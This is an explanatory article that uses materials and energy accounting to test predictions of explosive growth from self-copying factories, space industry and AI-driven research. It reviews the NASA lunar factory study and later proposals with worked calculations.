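# Resource and energy accounting as a test of runaway technology scenarios

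## How can counting materials and energy test a runaway growth scenario?

Resource and energy accounting tests predictions of explosive growth in technologies that help make more of themselves. As such a technology grows, so does its demand for ore, electricity, chips or machine time, though people who predict the growth usually don't mention this. Analysts can estimate that demand and compare it with what the world, or the machines themselves, could supply. If supply falls short, growth must be slower than predicted or stop earlier.

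The classic scenario is the self-copying factory, which digs up its own raw materials and builds a second factory that does the same. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) contains a detailed design for one on the Moon. Plans for space industry involve only partial self-copying. Mines, smelters and solar plants beyond Earth would make most of the equipment needed to build more of them, and rockets would bring the rest. In nanomachine scenarios, the factory is microscopic and assembles copies of itself from atoms and molecules, which raises the fear that it might use living things as raw material. Any machine, or set of machines, that can make a working copy of itself from inputs in its surroundings is commonly called a *replicator*.

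The AI scenario is at first more about research than factories. AI systems already do part of the work of designing and training their successors, and better successors can do more of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean that this loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but it needs chips to run on, and the chips need electricity. If AI systems later run mines and assembly lines, the scenario again becomes one about self-copying factories.

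### Why copying gives exponential growth

An ordinary factory adds the same amount of product every year, but a replicator adds an amount proportional to what is already there, because each copy makes more copies. A 100-tonne system that doubles once a year weighs 3,200 tonnes after five years and 102,400 tonnes after ten. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a comparison made by a NASA workshop in 1979. Starting with 100 tons of equipment on the Moon, machines that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years to produce a million tons of them, while machines that could also make more machines would need less than 20 years.

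A quantity N that grows at a continuous rate r obeys dN/dt = rN, so N(t) = N₀e^(rt). Its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693/r. A quantity growing at 7% a year therefore doubles in about ten years.

The other number that matters at the start is the mass of the seed, the first equipment that someone has to deliver before a self-copying system can begin to grow. Halving the seed's mass delays the whole schedule by only one doubling time. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) counts a factory as doubled when its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled, even if it has not built an exact replica of itself. With a doubling time under a year, the paper projects a large colony within two decades.

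In some AI scenarios, growth is faster than exponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. Ord objects that each trip around a feedback loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time, and that the model reaches infinity only because this time falls to zero, which he finds very unlikely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better training method takes months. AI might shorten both by a lot, but if there is a minimum time per loop and each loop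 improves the system by a fixed proportion, growth eventually becomes exponential. We therefore need to find out how long the physical steps take.

### The steps of an account

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who took part in the NASA study, argued that a replicator design is not credible until it is detailed enough to calculate throughput, the amount of material or product that a system processes per unit of time. To do this, an analyst lists everything that one copy requires, then divides the rate at which each input can arrive by the amount required. The input with the smallest result limits how fast copies can be made.

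Suppose one copy of a factory contains 60 tonnes of steel, 39 tonnes of glass and 1 tonne of electronics, and each factory can make 120 tonnes of steel, 39 tonnes of glass and 100 kilograms of electronics a year. That is enough steel for two copies a year and enough glass for one, but only enough electronics for a tenth of a copy, so the number of factories grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. Making more steel would not speed up this growth, because electronics would still limit it.

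Listing the inputs takes most of the work and leaves the most room for error. Omitting an input can only make growth look faster than it is. Treating a production recipe as fixed makes growth look slower than it is, because engineers facing a shortage of electronics would redesign the factory to use less, or would move machines and workers from steel to electronics. A good account has to address both problems, and a reader who sees a surprisingly short or long doubling time can usually start by checking for one of them.

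### Closure

Closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-copying system supplies for itself. Without some idea of a system's closure, calling it "self-copying" means very little. The NASA team imagined a robot whose only task is to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. The robot technically duplicates itself, but somebody else has done all the manufacturing. John von Neumann, the mathematician who first worked seriously on machine reproduction, pictured a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, and the team remarked that his machine, too, was supplied with some rather sophisticated parts.

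The team divided closure into matter (whether the system can make all its components), energy (whether it can generate enough power in the right form) and information (whether it can control the whole process). For each, the team asked whether the system could make every kind of item, enough of each, and fast enough. A system with complete closure still takes in soil and sunlight from outside, but it gathers them without help.

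Earlier studies of particular space manufacturing projects had concluded that 90–96% closure of materials was attainable. The remainder would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics and ball bearings. At 96% closure, a 100-tonne system that doubles every year needs 4 tonnes of imports in the first year and 2,048 tonnes in the tenth. If rockets can bring only 40 tonnes a year, then from the fifth year on the system can add only ten 100-tonne copies a year. Growth becomes linear, and after ten years the total is 7,600 tonnes instead of 102,400.

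The last gap is hard to close because a machine that fills it has parts of its own, and some of those may not be on the list. According to the NASA team, the list converges if making each part requires fewer than one new part on average, and otherwise it never ends. If it converges, a finite set of machines can copy itself. Human industry as a whole, with people working in it, clearly meets this condition, since it produced all its own machines. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

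### Stock limits and flow limits

Inputs run short in two ways. A stock limit is a total that can run out, such as the ore in a deposit. A flow limit is a rate that nobody can exceed, such as the sunlight that falls on a hectare each second. Donella Meadows worked through simple models of both in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). In one, an oil company owns a field that would last 200 years at the initial rate of extraction, and it expands its equipment by 5% a year, doubling it every 14 years. Extraction peaks after about 40 years. If the field turns out to be twice as large, the peak comes only about 14 years later. Under exponential growth, even if reserves are twice what geologists believe, the peak is delayed by only about one doubling time.

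A growing fishing fleet runs into a flow limit. Fish breed at a finite rate, so the fleet can keep catching them at that rate indefinitely, but it cannot keep growing. If the boats keep multiplying, they may reduce the stock so far that it never recovers, and the flow limit then becomes a stock limit. Sunlight also arrives at a finite rate, but using it does not reduce the Sun's future output.

Lack of space can also act as a flow limit. The NASA team cited a geometrical argument about identical units packed on a flat surface. A unit can add a neighbour on each free side, but once it is surrounded, it has no room for another copy. From then on, only the units at the edge multiply, and growth is quadratic (proportional to the square of time), which is far slower than exponential. The team thought transport corridors through the interior could get around this for a while, but still assumed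 that exponential growth cannot last in a finite environment.

### Energy payback time

Energy is worth counting separately because every other input takes energy to produce. A product's embodied energy is the energy used to make it and its materials. For an energy source, the energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it.

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and yields 10 MJ a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If a fleet of these panels supplies all the energy for making new ones, a thousand panels deliver 10,000 MJ a day, enough to make 100 more. The fleet can therefore grow by at most 10% a day. With r = 0.1, the doubling time is 0.693/0.1, or about seven days. This is shorter than the payback time because new panels help to make more panels before the original ones have produced as much energy as it took to make them.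 In general, the growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time.

This is an upper limit, and ordinary complications make growth slower. If half the energy goes to other uses, the fleet grows by 5% a day and doubles in two weeks. If each panel instead takes five days to make and needs all its energy at the start, the fleet grows by about 7% a day and doubles in nearly ten days, even though the payback time is the same. Neither estimate includes the energy needed to build the panel factory.

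The limit also applies only to a fleet that powers its own expansion. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012), which points to conference papers by J. M. Pearce and Timothy Gutowski, applies the same rule to renewable energy. An industry that grows faster than the inverse of its payback time consumes more energy than it delivers, so it does not reduce emissions while it grows at that rate. It can grow this fast for years if coal and gas plants supply the difference. In the terms of the previous pages, its energy closure is below 100%.

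### Ceilings, known methods and trends

Resource accounts produce three kinds of result, and people often quote one as if it were another.

A physical ceiling is a speed or size that no technology could exceed. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) estimates the shortest doubling time for a living self-replicator from two possible bottlenecks, the time needed to reproduce its molecules and the time needed to extract energy from its environment. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu note that people use around 0.01% of the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun, and conclude that fundamental limits are too distant to prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century.

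Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity for heat to become the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. Their position is closer to the previous one than it seems. Going from 0.01% of sunlight to all of it is a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so energy use that doubled every year would reach that ceiling in about 13 years. A ceiling can refute a claim that growth will continue forever or exceed a specific speed. It is poor evidence against more modest claims, and no evidence that growth will get anywhere near the ceiling.

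Researchers can use data on existing industrial processes to estimate how fast an economy could grow with known methods. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on existing US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The method, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) sets out in detail, uses official tables of what 398 industries buy from one another and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. The result is a strong reply to the objection that steelworks and machine shops cannot multiply that fast. It does not show that robots will be able to do all the work or that a society would choose to reinvest everything, and better methods could allow even faster growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers a more limited finding of the same type, that the computing used for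 each leading AI model could keep growing at its current rate until around 2030 without hitting fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production.

The growth rates of living things are stronger evidence of how fast industry could grow than a theoretical ceiling, but weaker evidence than a known method. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) notes that fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week, duckweed in less than 48 hours, and one species of bacterium in under ten minutes. Very fast copying is therefore physically possible, but nobody knows how to build a factory that works like a fruit fly. Closure also matters here, because bacteria reach their record speeds in a rich broth that people prepare for them.

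The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, a result that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites. Such growth is therefore possible, but the measurement does not show how long it will last. Binder calculates that an entire economy growing as fast as it can would take about a year to double. AI computing capacity can double faster because the industry does not rely on its own chips to build more chips, but takes an increasing share of factories, power and money from an economy that grows much more slowly. An industry that uses 1% of a country's electricity and doubles its use every year would need all of it in less than seven years, and after that it could grow only as fast as the electricity supply.

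## What did NASA find when it designed a factory that copies itself?

The theory of self-copying machines began as a problem in logic in the 1940s, when John von Neumann asked how a machine would have to be organised to build another like itself. According to Freitas and Zachary, he required that the machine be able to carry out any computation, handle the kinds of material it is made of, build any machine that a given set of part types allows, and itself be made of those parts. In his best-known version, a memory tape specifies which part the machine should look for and where to attach it. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape into it and switches it on.

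Copying the tape as a separate step avoids an infinite regress. A tape that described the whole machine, including the tape, would have to contain a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann's machine reads the tape once to build the body, then copies the tape without interpreting it. Biologists later discovered that living cells treat DNA the same way.

Von Neumann proved that the scheme works for an abstract version, a pattern in a grid of cells. But his proof assumes an unlimited supply of parts, so it gives no mass, power or copying time for a real machine. It doesn't rule out that the smallest real machine that can copy itself is as large as all of human industry. The NASA team tried to estimate the missing figures.

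### The seed

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara on automation in space. Its leaders had informally decided to avoid fully self-copying systems, which were controversial. Freitas and Merkle recount that Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that somebody look at self-copying systems. Four participants, including Freitas, then formed a team to do so. NASA published their design in 1982.

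The team sketched one factory that copies itself as a complete unit and might need gigawatts of power. It worked out a second design in more detail, in which the factory starts from a 100-tonne seed and grows outwards as a disc. The report's *Feasibility* section explains the choice of 100 tonnes. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and some equipment is hard to make smaller. The smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, and the seed contains two of 1.25 tonnes each. The team also adopted a "strawman" copying time of one year. It chose the seed mass and copying time first, then checked whether a design could meet them.

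The first factory is a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots scrape soil from a ring-shaped pit around it and carry the soil to hoppers. The chemical section separates the minerals, dissolves them in hydrofluoric acid and recovers metals, silicon and oxygen. The robots return the waste to the pit. A casting robot makes plaster moulds, mostly for aluminium parts, and a laser trims some of the parts. Other robots assemble new machinery at the edge of the disc, on a floor of basalt slabs that paving robots make by melting soil. A roof of solar cells expands along with the floor.

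The team estimated these masses and power needs for a seed that makes 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year:

| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Solar canopy | 22 | supplies 1,700 |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.14–20 | 0.3–345 |
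| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | 40 |
| Computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Fixed assembly robots, warehouse, vehicles | 2.1–3.2 | 16–36 |
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1 | not given |
| Total as printed | 63.1–145.6 | 470–11,500 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the chemical plant, because the team scaled its mass and power from earlier designs for space processing plants, which differed widely.

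### Enough of every element

To check whether lunar soil contains enough of each element, the team calculated an extraction ratio. This is the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of new factory. For element n it is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. The team set Eₙ at 0.93 for every element. If an element makes up 1% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil, the ratio is about 10.8. The plant can extract all the elements from the same soil one after another, so the element with the highest ratio determines how much soil the factory needs.

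If the plant processes only half as much soil, 5.4 kilograms per kilogram of factory, it gets half the amount of that one element it needs. If everything else is plentiful, the formula gives a closure of 99.5%. The factory still can't finish its copy, because the missing half a percent may be the wiring in every motor. A high closure by mass can therefore make a design look much closer to self-sufficient than it is.

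The team ran the calculation for three lists of elements. A factory containing the 84 elements that US industry uses would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A shorter list of 28 elements, also from US consumption data, would require 1,631 kilograms, and the 18 elements the team chose for its own factory would require 45. All three reach 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms, so most of the soil is needed to go from 90% to 100%.

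The planned seed can copy itself in one year only because its designers left out most of the chemical elements. It processes 4,000 tonnes of soil a year, and one 100-tonne copy with all 84 elements would take 298,400 tonnes, or about 75 years of digging. The appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility) gives a longer range of 100 to 1,000 years.

The designers arrived at the 18 elements by listing what the machines contain, adding whatever is needed to produce it, and repeating this for each addition until the list stopped growing. Computer chips, for example, need traces of boron. Purifying boron takes chlorine, extracting chlorine from lunar minerals takes sulphuric acid, and sulphuric acid contains hydrogen. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types, and 11 other chemicals.

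The team next checked whether the soil held enough of each element. A year's supply of 4,000 tonnes contains up to 400 tonnes of iron and 280 tonnes of aluminium, but only 4 kilograms of boron and 200 kilograms of hydrogen. The boron is enough for at least a tonne of chips. Hydrogen is the critical element, because acids, ammonia and water all contain it. The chemicals on the team's list require 190 of the 200 kilograms, which leaves 5% for leaks and spills.

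That margin assumes that the plant recovers all the hydrogen. At the 93% recovery that the team assumed elsewhere, the supply is 186 kilograms, which is less than the factory needs. Another table in the same report gives slightly more hydrogen in the soil of the lunar plains, which would restore the margin. Whether the factory can supply its own hydrogen therefore depends on the second digit of the estimates. The team recognized this risk and suggested remedies, including digging where the soil is richer in hydrogen, copying more slowly and importing a little hydrogen from Earth.

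### A million parts

Besides having the right elements, a factory that copies itself must be able to turn them into every bolt and bearing it contains. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, the next appendix, states that proving this would require a complete list of parts and a demonstration that the factory can make all of them within a year. The team estimated that such a proof would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, and did not attempt it.

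Instead, the team reasoned from a typical part. If the average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, the seed has about a million parts. A casting robot that makes 100 moulds at a time would have to finish a batch every 52 minutes. The team thought four processes could make most parts: plaster casting, depositing metal vapour, extrusion and laser cutting. It assumed the seed would contain about a thousand copies of each kind of part, so it would need only about a thousand kinds. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a modern jet aircraft has more than 200,000 unique parts. A lunar factory could use simpler machines, but nobody had designed them.

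The report also argues that the problem must have a solution, because all the machines in the world contain a finite number of kinds of parts, and a finite number of operations can make them. This is true, but we can't tell from it whether the finite set of machines would weigh 100 tonnes or 100 million tonnes.

### Power and instructions

According to *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, the factory's solar canopy delivers about 150 watts per square metre, so a roof over the 120-metre disc supplies 1.7 megawatts. Over a year of sunshine, that comes to about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of new factory. A recent estimate for one lunar material suggests that this is a reasonable amount of energy. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) estimates that producing liquid oxygen from lunar ilmenite, an iron-titanium mineral, takes 24.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, from digging to storage.

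But 1.7 megawatts is enough only if the chemical plant is efficient. At the top of the team's range of estimates, the factory needs 11.5 megawatts, nearly seven times what the canopy supplies. The team expected the lower values to apply, because acid chemistry at low temperature uses much less energy than melting rock. The design also could not avoid the two-week lunar night. Without energy storage, the factory stands idle during the night, so a working year takes two calendar years.

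The team estimated that describing the whole seed would take 272 billion bits, based on guesses about the length of the manuals, such as 200 printed pages for each unit of the acid plant. Storage is no longer an obstacle, since 272 billion bits are 34 gigabytes and fit on a phone. Running the factory without people is harder. The team allowed for operators on Earth to control the robots, but then more factories need more operators. If each factory needs ten, the number of factories cannot grow faster than the workforce.

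On paper, the baseline design needed nothing from Earth after the seed. But the team thought it might well be cheaper to settle for 90–95% closure and import the rest as vitamin parts.

### The chip plant

Electronics is the weakest entry in the budget. The fabrication appendix lists the microcircuit plant at 7 tonnes and perhaps 20 kilowatts, citing only a personal communication for both figures. The table of seed masses lists electronics at 3 tonnes, in brackets, but the printed total of 63.1 tonnes excludes it. The solar canopy depends on the same kind of technology because its cells need very pure silicon, and according to the chemical appendix, the team had not thoroughly investigated how to purify it.

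In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible* (2016), Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, writes that a modern chip factory costs around 10 billion dollars or euros, uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes, and needs a large stock of reagents. A single machine that prints the finest patterns on today's chips weighs more than the entire NASA seed. A lunar factory would not need such advanced chips, and equipment for the coarse circuits of 1980 was far smaller. But even an old-fashioned chip plant buys its pure chemicals, lenses and pumps from other factories, and the 7 tonnes would have to include the means to make those too.

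Freitas and Merkle quote George Friedman's observation that many tons of equipment produce only a few ounces of microchips, which is why chips top everyone's list of imports. Whether to import them depends on how many copies one wants. The seed's computer weighs 2.2 tonnes. If a chip plant really weighed 7 tonnes, sending one with the seed would save mass by the fourth copy, compared with importing every computer whole. If it weighed 7,000 tonnes, it would save mass only after about 3,200 copies, or nearly twelve doublings. In that case, a sensible plan would be to grow using imported chips first and build the chip plant later.

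Such a plant also needs supplies. According to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a local factory saves mass only if its products replace more imports than it consumes, including reagents, electrodes and the reference samples used to check purity. A factory that fails this test can't save mass by producing more.

Ellery would do without chips. "Trying to create solid-state electronics would be virtually impossible on the moon," he says in *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*. He proposes vacuum tubes, the glass valves used in early radios and computers, which require only nickel, tungsten, glass and the iron alloy Kovar. The tubes would form simple artificial neurons, and small magnetic rings would store the programs. In a set of slides, Ellery also keeps the list of parts short by using motors as flywheels to store energy and vacuum tubes to turn heat into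 electricity.

This makes materials closure easier and information closure harder. Each magnetic ring stores one bit, so even if a ring weighed only a tenth of a milligram, storing the 272 billion bits in NASA's description would take 27 tonnes of rings, more than a quarter of the seed's mass. Ellery expects neural circuits to be much more compact than a general-purpose computer, so his factory might need a far shorter description, but he has not shown that such a description would be enough to run a mine and a smelter.

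Some materials remain scarce in his scheme as well. *Lunar Demandite* (2022) lists copper, sodium and the halogens (which include chlorine and fluorine) as the Moon's main shortages. Ellery would look for nickel, cobalt and tungsten in the remains of asteroids that struck the Moon. He would bring sodium and chlorine from Earth as ordinary salt and recycle them. He considers this import useful because people could stop the copying by withholding the salt.

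*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also relies on asteroid material for full closure, and proposes nuclear reactors that use lunar resources. Reactors would run through the night, which could halve the doubling time in calendar years. The NASA team had rejected a nuclear plant for its larger factory as too heavy and too difficult to copy. By the NASA team's soil data, the 4,000 tonnes that the seed digs up in a year contain only about 3 kilograms of uranium, so the reactors would need richer ore or far more digging.

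### How fast would it really grow?

The most striking results in *Feasibility*'s growth schedule are an annual output of a million tonnes after ten working years and about 4 billion tonnes after 18. The second figure is roughly what all human industry produced at the time of the study. Ten working years would take 20 calendar years, and 18 would take 36. Both results also assume what the team called "fast exponential" growth, in which all existing factories cooperate on the next copy. Under ordinary doubling, output after 18 working years is 13 million tonnes, about 280 times less.

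The fast version amounts to continuous growth at 100% a year, with a doubling time of 0.69 working years. It works only if any number of factories can share the work on one copy without delay. With 10,000 factories, the next one would have to go from soil to finished machinery in 53 minutes, but the casting robot takes 52 minutes to make a single batch of moulds. Working on many copies at once would avoid this problem, but each copy would take longer and growth would be slower.

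Ordinary doubling depends on the one-year copying time, which the team assumed. Its mass estimates allow a rough check. The equipment makes 100 tonnes a year, so dividing its own mass by that output gives the copying time. At the low end, 63 tonnes plus 7 for the chip plant gives 0.7 working years. At the high end, the canopy has to be nearly seven times as large to supply 11.5 megawatts, which brings the seed to about 280 tonnes and the copying time to 2.8 working years. That range is roughly 1.4 to 5.6 calendar years, so ten doublings would take 14 to 56 years, assuming that the factory can make everything on its parts list and that the chip plant weighs 7 tonnes.

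If 5% of each copy comes from Earth and deliveries keep up, the doubling time gets slightly shorter, because the factory makes only 95% of each copy itself. But the deliveries have to keep doubling too. On the ordinary schedule, a 5% share in the 18th working year is 655,000 tonnes, or about 26,000 times the load of an Apollo mission.

Constant deliveries make growth linear, as in the earlier example of 96% closure, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If 5% of the factory's mass is imported, 100 tonnes of imports per working year are enough for 2,000 tonnes of new factory, and the system can double annually only until it weighs that much. At 20,000 tonnes the next doubling takes ten years, and at 200,000 tonnes it takes a hundred. Cutting the imported share from 5% to 1% allows only about two more fast doublings before growth slows in the same way. If rocket capacity grows, the factories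 eventually grow at the same rate as the rockets. Whether runaway growth is possible therefore depends on the last few percent of closure, which matter little to a small lunar base.

*Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, an abstract from a 2024 space congress, proposes landing a smaller seed of 10 tonnes and letting it grow to 100 before it makes its first copy. This would cut the delivered mass by 90% but add a little over three doublings. However, NASA's chemical processing could not be scaled down enough to fit this seed. At a tenth of their original mass, the acid plants would together weigh 250 kilograms, a quarter of the practical minimum for one plant.

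### What engineers have built

In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team judged that lunar materials were "probably sufficient" for a self-copying factory, but that a final design would have to wait for demonstrations. It proposed four stages of these. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, it would also assemble other products. In the third, it would have to make all the parts from metal bars and sheets, including parts for the machines that make parts. In the fourth, it would start from soil. NASA did not fund the programme after Frosch left in 1981.

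The roboticist Gregory Chirikjian later studied self-copying lunar factories, drawing on prototypes, analysis and earlier literature. He concluded, in a passage Freitas and Merkle quote, that such factories "do in fact appear to be feasible". Like the NASA study, his work supports the idea but doesn't demonstrate a complete copying cycle.

Industry came closest to the first stage. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant in which robots would make other robots while 100 people supervised. The plant did not make all of its own machines and components. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, does a small part of the third stage. It prints its own plastic parts, but people supply the metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors and assemble it.

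Ellery has concentrated on motors and controllers, because with those a machine could make most other machines. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (Ellery, 2017) reports motors with 3D-printed cores of plastic and iron particles, but not yet a fully printed motor. A circuit of two artificial neurons had steered a small robot around obstacles, but his group had not printed any electronics. Ellery expected a working prototype similar to RepRap within six years. He also expected a million machines on the Moon six years after the first one arrived, assuming that each generation takes six months. Six months is a quarter of the two calendar years in NASA's schedule, and he gives no throughput calculation for it. The 2024 papers that Carleton University lists for his laboratory are about extracting aluminium from lunar soil and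 3D-printing components for robots.

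## How quickly could industry in space build itself up?

While the NASA team was designing a factory that would take two calendar years to copy itself, another group was working on one that would take 90 days. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wanted to build solar power satellites, huge orbiting collectors that would beam energy to Earth. Launching all the material from Earth would have cost too much, so he hoped to make them mostly from lunar soil. His Space Studies Institute in Princeton held workshops in 1978 and 1979 on how to start doing this.

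### A copy every 90 days

O'Neill (1980), in *Recent Work on Use of Lunar Materials for SPS Construction*, proposed a small lunar base with a chemical plant, a machine shop and a mass driver (an electromagnetic track that throws soil into space). A second plant in orbit would process the soil. The machine shops would make the simple, heavy parts, which would account for about 90% of each new installation's weight. Earth would supply all the electronics and precision parts.

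The conference volume *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-tonne lunar base that builds a copy of itself in three months. In that time, its six-tonne chemical plant processes 60 tonnes of material, a rate of 40 times its own mass a year, and produces 24 tonnes of oxygen, 12 of silicon, 8 of aluminium and 3 of iron. A six-tonne machine shop makes 33 tonnes of finished products, and about four tonnes more come from Earth. With two bases, 4,700 tonnes of lunar soil can be sent into space each year. Six more doublings take 540 days and raise the annual total to 300,000 tonnes, enough for at least 90% of the mass of one solar power satellite a year.

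O'Neill checked the machine shop's output against factories in Japan and found it well within ordinary practice. The materials are harder to reconcile, because the aluminium, iron and silicon add up to 23 tonnes, so at least 10 of the 33 tonnes of products would have to be glass, ceramic or slag. Without a parts list, nobody can tell whether the products could contain that much of those materials and still work.

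O'Neill assumed that sixteen flights of an unmodified Space Shuttle would carry 107 tonnes of equipment and 340 tonnes of propellant to low Earth orbit. People would install the lunar base and return only occasionally, and a crew in orbit would mainly do maintenance. The machine shops would be about 90% automated. Operators on Earth would direct many of the machines by radio and television, and local microprocessors would handle anything that could not wait three seconds for a signal to travel to Earth and back.

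Sixteen flights cover only the first installations. Each new lunar base needs four tonnes from Earth, and each new orbital plant needs seven. In the last doubling, 64 new bases and 64 new plants would need 704 tonnes within 90 days, or about 25 Shuttle loads. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. Even if every machine worked, deliveries at that rate would have limited the plan to about three doublings, after which growth would have become linear.

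A later version in *Space Solar Power Review Vol 12 Num 3&4* avoids the limit by assuming that the facilities copy themselves entirely from lunar material and that the equipment is reliable enough to run without people in space. Leaving out the living quarters cuts the first lunar base to 25 tonnes and the orbital plant from 70 tonnes to 58. But complete self-copying and that level of reliability are the two hardest parts of the problem. According to *Space Solar Power Review Vol 13 Num 1&2*, the institute had only partly worked out a schedule for the original plan, and NASA did little research on it afterwards.

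### Starting with worse machines

NASA's seed had to contain every kind of machine from the first day, and O'Neill's had to keep importing what it could not make. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) suggested a middle course. A few modern machines would land and build cruder ones, which would then build better ones over several generations.

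The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and needs 64 kilowatts. It has five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Because the first lunar alloys would be poor, the second generation weighs 2.5 times as much as equivalent equipment from Earth. The ratio falls to 1.5 in the third generation and to 1 in the fourth. Electronics come from Earth at first. The share made on the Moon is 90% in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth.

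The site matters too. Ice near the lunar poles contains the hydrogen that was scarce in NASA's design, and a few peaks there get sunlight most of the time.

Metzger and colleagues put all this into a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time, usually with two years per generation. The whole process takes about 20 years. The results vary enormously with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Result |
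|---|---|
| Printers at full rate, sunlight 70% of the time | 41 tonnes landed; 40,000 tonnes of industry and up to 100,000 robots |
| Printers at half that rate | 12 tonnes landed; 156 tonnes of industry and 60 robots |
| Sunlight 40% of the time instead of 70% | Final industry more than ten times smaller |
| Robots three times slower at assembly | About 83 tonnes landed |
| Robots three times faster | About 12 tonnes landed |

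Halving the production rate makes the final industry more than 200 times smaller, because the loss compounds over every generation. Metzger and colleagues regard the slow case as a deliberate choice that saves launches and delays the benefits by about eight years, but the slow case would be unavoidable if the printers turn out to be slow.

How quickly industry in space could grow depends mainly on how much each kilogram of machinery produces. If each printer makes half a kilogram per hour, the first set of machinery produces about 3.2 times its mass in a year. O'Neill's lunar base produces 3.6 times its mass, and NASA's factory produces half its mass per calendar year. But commercial printers of the time printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms per hour. At that speed, according to Metzger and colleagues, each generation of machinery could take as long as ten years to produce the next.

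Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the factory has to copy them too. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70% of the time needs almost six months to print its own mass (the paper gives about three). A crude successor weighing 2.5 times as much would take 15 months. The factory cannot copy itself faster than this however many printers it has, even if everything else in it weighs nothing. The proposed remedy is to print moulds and cast the parts in aluminium or iron, which should raise output to a kilogram an hour.

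Making parts locally becomes important as the industry grows. Electronics make up about 5% of the mass of the first set of equipment. At the same percentage, a 40,000-tonne industry would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, almost 50 times the mass of everything landed under the plan. Making 99% of them on the Moon would reduce the imports to 20 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues therefore want lunar chip making by the fifth generation, starting with chips much coarser than Earth's. They expect robots to build the necessary printing machines as easily as people do, but give no mass for the supply chain behind those machines.

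*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger, 2016), a later paper, restates the upper case as 42 tonnes landed and up to 100,000 tonnes built. Metzger says this reduces launch mass by more than 20,000 to one, but the two figures give about 2,400 to one. He also calls the modelling simplistic and says it was meant to motivate a larger study, which nobody had funded. The model is good evidence of which assumptions matter most, but the specific tonnages it produces are only weakly supported.

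### Breakdowns and dust

Equipment failures lengthen the doubling time of a slow replicator much more than that of a fast one. If 20% of the equipment fails each year, a doubling time of 90 days lengthens to 97 days, while one of two years lengthens to almost five years.

That calculation assumes the remaining machines can carry on, which is not true at the start. The first set in the 2013 plan has one metal refinery, so if it breaks, the printers soon run out of metal. Metzger expects frequent failures, because engineers have not yet adapted mining and manufacturing equipment well to the Moon. He also thought robots could not yet diagnose and repair other robots. Several replacements sent from Earth might fail for the same reason before anyone found the cause.

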